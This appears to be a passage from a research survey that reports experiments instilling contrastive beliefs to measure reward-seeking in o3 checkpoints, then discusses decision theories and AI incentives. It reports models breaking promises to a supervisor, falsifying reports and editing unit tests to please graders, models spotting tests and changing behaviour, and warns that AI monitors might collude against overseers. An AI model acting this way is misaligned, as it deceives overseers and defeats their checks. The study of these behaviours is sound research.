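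Instilling one belief is not enough, because a model told that graders like a certain coding style might infer that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore train two copies of each model. One copy learns that the grader prefers a feature f and that another authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite)

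A positive gap means the model tends to choose what the grader prefers. The documents describe what each authority prefers but not how any model behaves, so the model has no example to imitate.

The main experiments used four checkpoints from different stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. The first set of experiments used three Python style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotes. The researchers set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, and these authorities against one another, using 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

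A further experiment created a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its coding task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
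| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

In each case, the model also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues finetuned versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please a known authority. The method usually identified that authority, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They also applied the method to models that had learned to cheat by editing the unit tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. On one style feature, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

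### Which intervention an instilled belief resembles

The finetuning changed neither the grader nor the rewards it gives. In the terms of section 2, it most closely matches a pre-policy intervention on the grader's mechanism that only the model can see and that never takes effect. The model holds the belief in every episode and can choose its behaviour accordingly, but nothing else adapts.

The result also helps identify whose incentives we are measuring. The simple thermostat adapts to a rewired heater only if its designers redesign it. The late checkpoint, however, changed its behaviour to suit a grader it had only read about, even though no grader rewarded it for doing so. This is evidence that the model itself had acquired some of the training process's goal-directedness.

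However, the intervention had a side effect, because the early checkpoint broke its promise less often after finetuning on either set of documents than before any finetuning. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made the model think more about honesty in general. Comparing the two copies removes side effects that they share, but not any that differ between them. Also, the models' written reasoning often mentioned the grader's preferences but almost never those of the other authorities, so the models may seldom have weighed the two against each other.

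### The same claim in a prompt

Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the authorities' preferences in the prompt. This is closer to an action-level test, because the weights stay fixed and the new information lasts only one episode. Both the early and the late checkpoint shifted towards the grader, but the late one did not consistently shift more. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, the gap between grader and users was 56 points for the early checkpoint and 69 for the late one, while the gap between grader and leadership was 50 points for the early checkpoint and 48 for the late one. When they appeared in the system's or developer's instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

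The researchers conclude that prompts can detect reward-seeking but cannot rank checkpoints by it. They argue this partly because they expected reward-seeking to increase during training, which matches the finetuning results, but this expectation cannot settle which method is right. The instability of the prompt results is better evidence. Adding one line that made the prompt look like a test changed the gaps for a newer model, gpt-5.5, from 19 and 40 points to −9 and −5. In some transcripts, models recognised the conflict as a test and deliberately chose against the grader. The late checkpoint was also worse at following prompted instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps even if it were equally reward-seeking.

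Finetuning avoids stating the conflict in the prompt, where a model might recognise it as a test. The researchers scanned about 21,000 outputs from the o3 checkpoints and found no clear case of a model doubting the implanted claims, though a model could doubt them without writing it down. If finetuning produces no gap, the model may not be reward-seeking or may not have adopted the belief, and it is hard to tell which.

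### Ends, means and graders that adapt

A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid modification or gain influence later. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, notes that its definition of reward-seeking does not distinguish these motives. The second step of Kenton and colleagues' procedure suggests a way to do so. Researchers would also have to convince the model that the grader's approval has no further consequences, then check whether it still follows the grader's preferences.

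The experiments also leave open whether a model would try to influence a grader that adapts to it, because they varied only what the grader rewards. To test this, researchers could teach two copies of the model the same facts about the grader's current preferences. One copy would also learn that engineers regularly refit the grader to the model's outputs, while the other would learn that the grader is frozen. If the first copy gave up reward now to change what the refitted grader would reward, and the second did not, the model would be responding to the policy-level intervention.

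## Does decision theory say which intervention is right?

Decision theorists study how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. They disagree about whether to judge an option by changing one action or the whole policy. Their standard test case is Newcomb's problem, introduced in section 7. In the usual version, the transparent box holds $1,000, the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. She has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box ("one-boxing"), and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both ("two-boxing"). Her prediction is a fitted variable, because it depends on the agent's policy but not on a last-minute change of action.

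Philosophers have not settled the matter. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a 2009 survey with 931 responses, in which 31.4 percent of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3 percent favoured one-boxing.

### Three quantities to maximise

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, distinguish the main theories by the expected utility that an agent following each of them maximises:

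- causal decision theory: E[U | do(D = d), obs]
- evidential decision theory: E[U | D = d, obs]
- functional decision theory: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

D is the action, D̃ is the policy, and obs is what the agent has observed. The model behind these formulas gives the action a probability before the agent chooses, because conditioning on the action requires one. An influence diagram does not include this probability.

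The causal formula uses an action-level intervention. If the opaque box is full with probability p, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever the predictor did.

The evidential formula treats the action as evidence about the prediction. An agent that one-boxes will find the box full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

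The functional formula gives the same two figures for a different reason, since replacing the policy changes the prediction. In the notation of section 2, switching from one-boxing to two-boxing has a direct term of +$1,000 and a refitting term of −$980,000.

Evidential and functional agents choose differently when an action is correlated with an outcome that the policy doesn't affect. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use an old example in which a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. An evidential agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Causal and functional agents both smoke, because neither the action nor the policy affects the lesion. Some versions of evidential theory avoid this result,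 but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that they also two-box in Newcomb's problem.

### When the agent can see the prediction

Suppose both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box if she expects the agent to one-box on seeing it full. She has to predict this response because, if she predicted only the action, an agent that one-boxed only when the second box was empty would always prove her wrong.

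An agent that sees the million learns nothing more about the box from its own action, so evidential and causal agents both take the extra $1,000. The predictor foresees this, so they usually find the second box empty, and their expected winnings are $11,000. A functional agent takes only the second box whenever it is full. If it takes both boxes whenever the second is empty, its expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

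To get this result, an agent that chooses a policy instead of an action must also evaluate policies without conditioning on what it has seen, as MacDermott and colleagues explain. They call this property *updatelessness*. If the agent takes it as given that the box is full, the best policy is still to take both boxes.

Likewise, suppose a recommender in design B has always shown calm posts and can read its current click predictor. It will prefer "always polarising" only if it evaluates each policy with the predictor that policy would produce.

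### Two copies of one program

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each earns $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The copies cannot communicate, so a causal agent defects, since defecting gains it $1,000 whatever the other does. An evidential agent cooperates, because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will too.

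The effect of a policy-level intervention here depends on what we imagine changing. If we physically rewrite one agent's policy, the other agent keeps the old one, so defection still gains $1,000. If we suppose that their shared program gives a different output wherever it runs, both agents change together, and cooperation is better. MacDermott and colleagues call the first kind of dependence physical and the second logical. Functional decision theory uses logical dependence.

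Soares and Fallenstein (2014) note in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that, in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of an agent, a programmer who can alter one agent after the copying should make it defect, but a programmer writing the program that both copies will run should make it cooperate. Both are ordinary physical interventions, made at different times. The functional theorist goes further and asks an agent that is already running to reason as if it were choosing the output of the shared program.

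The table gives the results for five of the theories that MacDermott and colleagues classify.

| Theory | Opaque box | Transparent boxes | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | two-box | two-box | defect |
| Evidential | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one-box | one-box | defect |
| Updateless evidential | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| Functional | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

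The policy-level intervention used for the recommender matches the updateless causal row. It doesn't require logical dependence, because a policy physically influences the click predictor through the logs that engineers fit it to.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody yet knows how to infer logical dependence from observation and experiment, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem in functional decision theory. William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is always a fact to infer. Suppose two calculators show the same answers, except that one puts a minus sign in front of each. Whether they run the same algorithm depends on what the sign means to their users. MacAskill adds that a predictor might rely only on the agent's nationality, if Scots tended to one-box and the English to two-box. This predictor does not run the agent's algorithm,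 so an agent following functional decision theory would presumably two-box.

### Future actions as evidence

Everitt, Leike and Hutter find two ways to extend evidential decision theory to agents that act repeatedly. An *action-evidential* agent conditions its beliefs only on the action it is about to take. A *policy-evidential* agent also conditions on everything it plans to do later, including in situations that may never arise.

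The paper illustrates the difference with a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If it doesn't, it may later meet a kitten. Neither kind of evidential agent would pet the kitten, because petting is evidence of infection. The policy-evidential agent counts this plan as evidence of good health from the start, so it skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't count the plan as evidence before it meets a kitten, so it pays for the test. A causal agent also sees the doctor, but pets the kitten if it meets one.

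Everitt, Leike and Hutter also prove that the corresponding two versions of causal decision theory are identical. This is consistent with the Newcomb results, where the causal agent does much better by choosing a policy, because "policy" has a different meaning in their theorem. There it means a plan for the agent's remaining actions, and intervening on those actions gives no evidence about a prediction already made. The policy in the functional formula is the rule that the predictor read before she filled the box.

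For the same reason, their policy-evidential agent still conditions on the past, so it is not updateless and takes both boxes once it has seen what they contain. It knows this in advance, so it would rather not look. The value of information can therefore be negative for an evidential agent, although it is never negative under the definition in section 3.

### The causal theorist's reply

Causal theorists accept that one-boxers usually leave richer, and many would arrange to be one-boxers if they could do so before the prediction. In an example from *Sequential Extensions*, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for two-boxing. Under the contract, one-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the box contains. A causal agent signs if the predictor has yet to decide, since the contract raises its expected winnings from $11,000 to $690,000, but it refuses if the predictor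 has already decided.

Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that this does not make one-boxing a rational choice. An agent that binds itself beforehand makes its decision then, and when it later takes one box, it is carrying out a plan rather than deciding. Which policy is best to have is a different question from which act is rational now, and on this view only the second question is about choice.

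MacAskill similarly distinguishes the standard for a right act from the best procedure for making decisions. A chess player wins by checkmate but plays better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. One can likewise use causal decision theory to evaluate acts, characters and rules separately. Defecting against a twin may then be the right act, even though it is best to be the kind of person who cooperates.

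MacAskill also argues that policy-level choice can require an agent to accept a certain disaster. In his example, an agent must choose between two boxes. It can see that the left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn it to death if it takes that box. The right-hand box is safe but costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right-hand box. An agent that follows functional decision theory takes the left-hand box and burns to death, because agents with that policy almost always find the box empty and save $100. MacAskill thinks that an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the better one.

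Schwarz questions whether one-boxers do better in general. Suppose a demon puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box only for people who would two-box in Newcomb's original problem. Everybody takes both boxes in this new problem, but those who would two-box in the original get $1,001,000, and those who would one-box get $1,000. Without knowing which of the two problems is more common, we cannot say which disposition earns more overall.

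### The case for choosing policies

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent can get the benefits of binding itself without doing so. If it would have been rational to commit to one-boxing, and the agent predictably acts as if it had committed, the predictor will fill the box. A causal agent would change its own decision procedure before future Newcomb problems if it could. They think a theory is a poor candidate for the correct account of rationality if following it means abandoning it. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, also defend functional decision theory, with a counterexample in which the best action is worse than another by causal standards.

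Yudkowsky and Soares compare theories only on "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on nothing but the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. This excludes Schwarz's demon, which rewards behaviour in a different problem. They admit that they cannot yet define fairness formally, and Schwarz sees no reason to call the demon less fair than Newcomb's predictor.

In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski offers a clearer standard, which is to judge each policy by its expected utility before the agent has observed anything. By this standard, going left in the bomb case is better unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill objects that an agent should use new evidence. For example, someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but then learned that they prefer hummus should choose hummus. Demski answers that "choose whichever you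 turn out to like" was the best policy from the start. An updateless agent can still respond to what it sees, but it chooses its responses by how well they do across everything it might have seen.

Demski's standard makes the disagreement precise but does not resolve it, because a causal theorist can accept every calculation and still deny that an agent looking at a bomb should care about the cases in which it would have found none. Causal and functional theorists disagree only about choices made after the prediction. Before it, both would choose the one-boxing policy. Likewise, engineers who choose a recommender's policy before fitting its click predictor have causal reasons to count the effects of refitting.

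### What an analyst needs to know

Predicting what a trained system will do depends on which comparison its training or its own reasoning uses, whether or not that comparison is rational. A value-based learner ends up two-boxing even if one-boxing is rational (section 7). If a company trains many agents on Newcomb's problem and keeps the one with the highest average winnings, it will probably keep a one-boxer, even if two-boxing is rational.

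Deciding what to build is a further question. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, allows that an engineer might do well to build an agent that refuses blackmail or cooperates with its copies. But the engineer could also get this behaviour from a causal agent by changing its goals, for example by making it care about its copies' payoffs.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that earlier incentive analysis assumed causal agents, and that agents following other decision theories will face different incentives. An ordinary influence diagram of Newcomb's problem has no path from the action to the contents of the opaque box, so it correctly implies that a causal agent has no instrumental control incentive on those contents. But an evidential agent gives up $1,000 because of what its choice indicates about the box, and an analyst who relied on the diagram would wrongly expect it to take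 both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless evidential decision theory is probably good enough for analysing the incentives of machine-learning systems, since it needs no account of logical dependence.

They also describe how to estimate each quantity from data. For the evidential quantity, it is enough to observe similar agents' actions and rewards. For the causal one, an experimenter assigns actions at random, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. For the updateless causal one, the experimenter assigns whole policies at random. With the recommender, that would mean running different policies on separate groups of users and refitting a predictor for each group.

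An analyst who assumes the wrong comparison could misjudge a safety measure. Some proposals for controlling AI systems have several agents monitor one another, on the assumption that each does best by acting against the others. MacDermott and colleagues warn that agents that reason like the cooperating twins might collude against their overseers.
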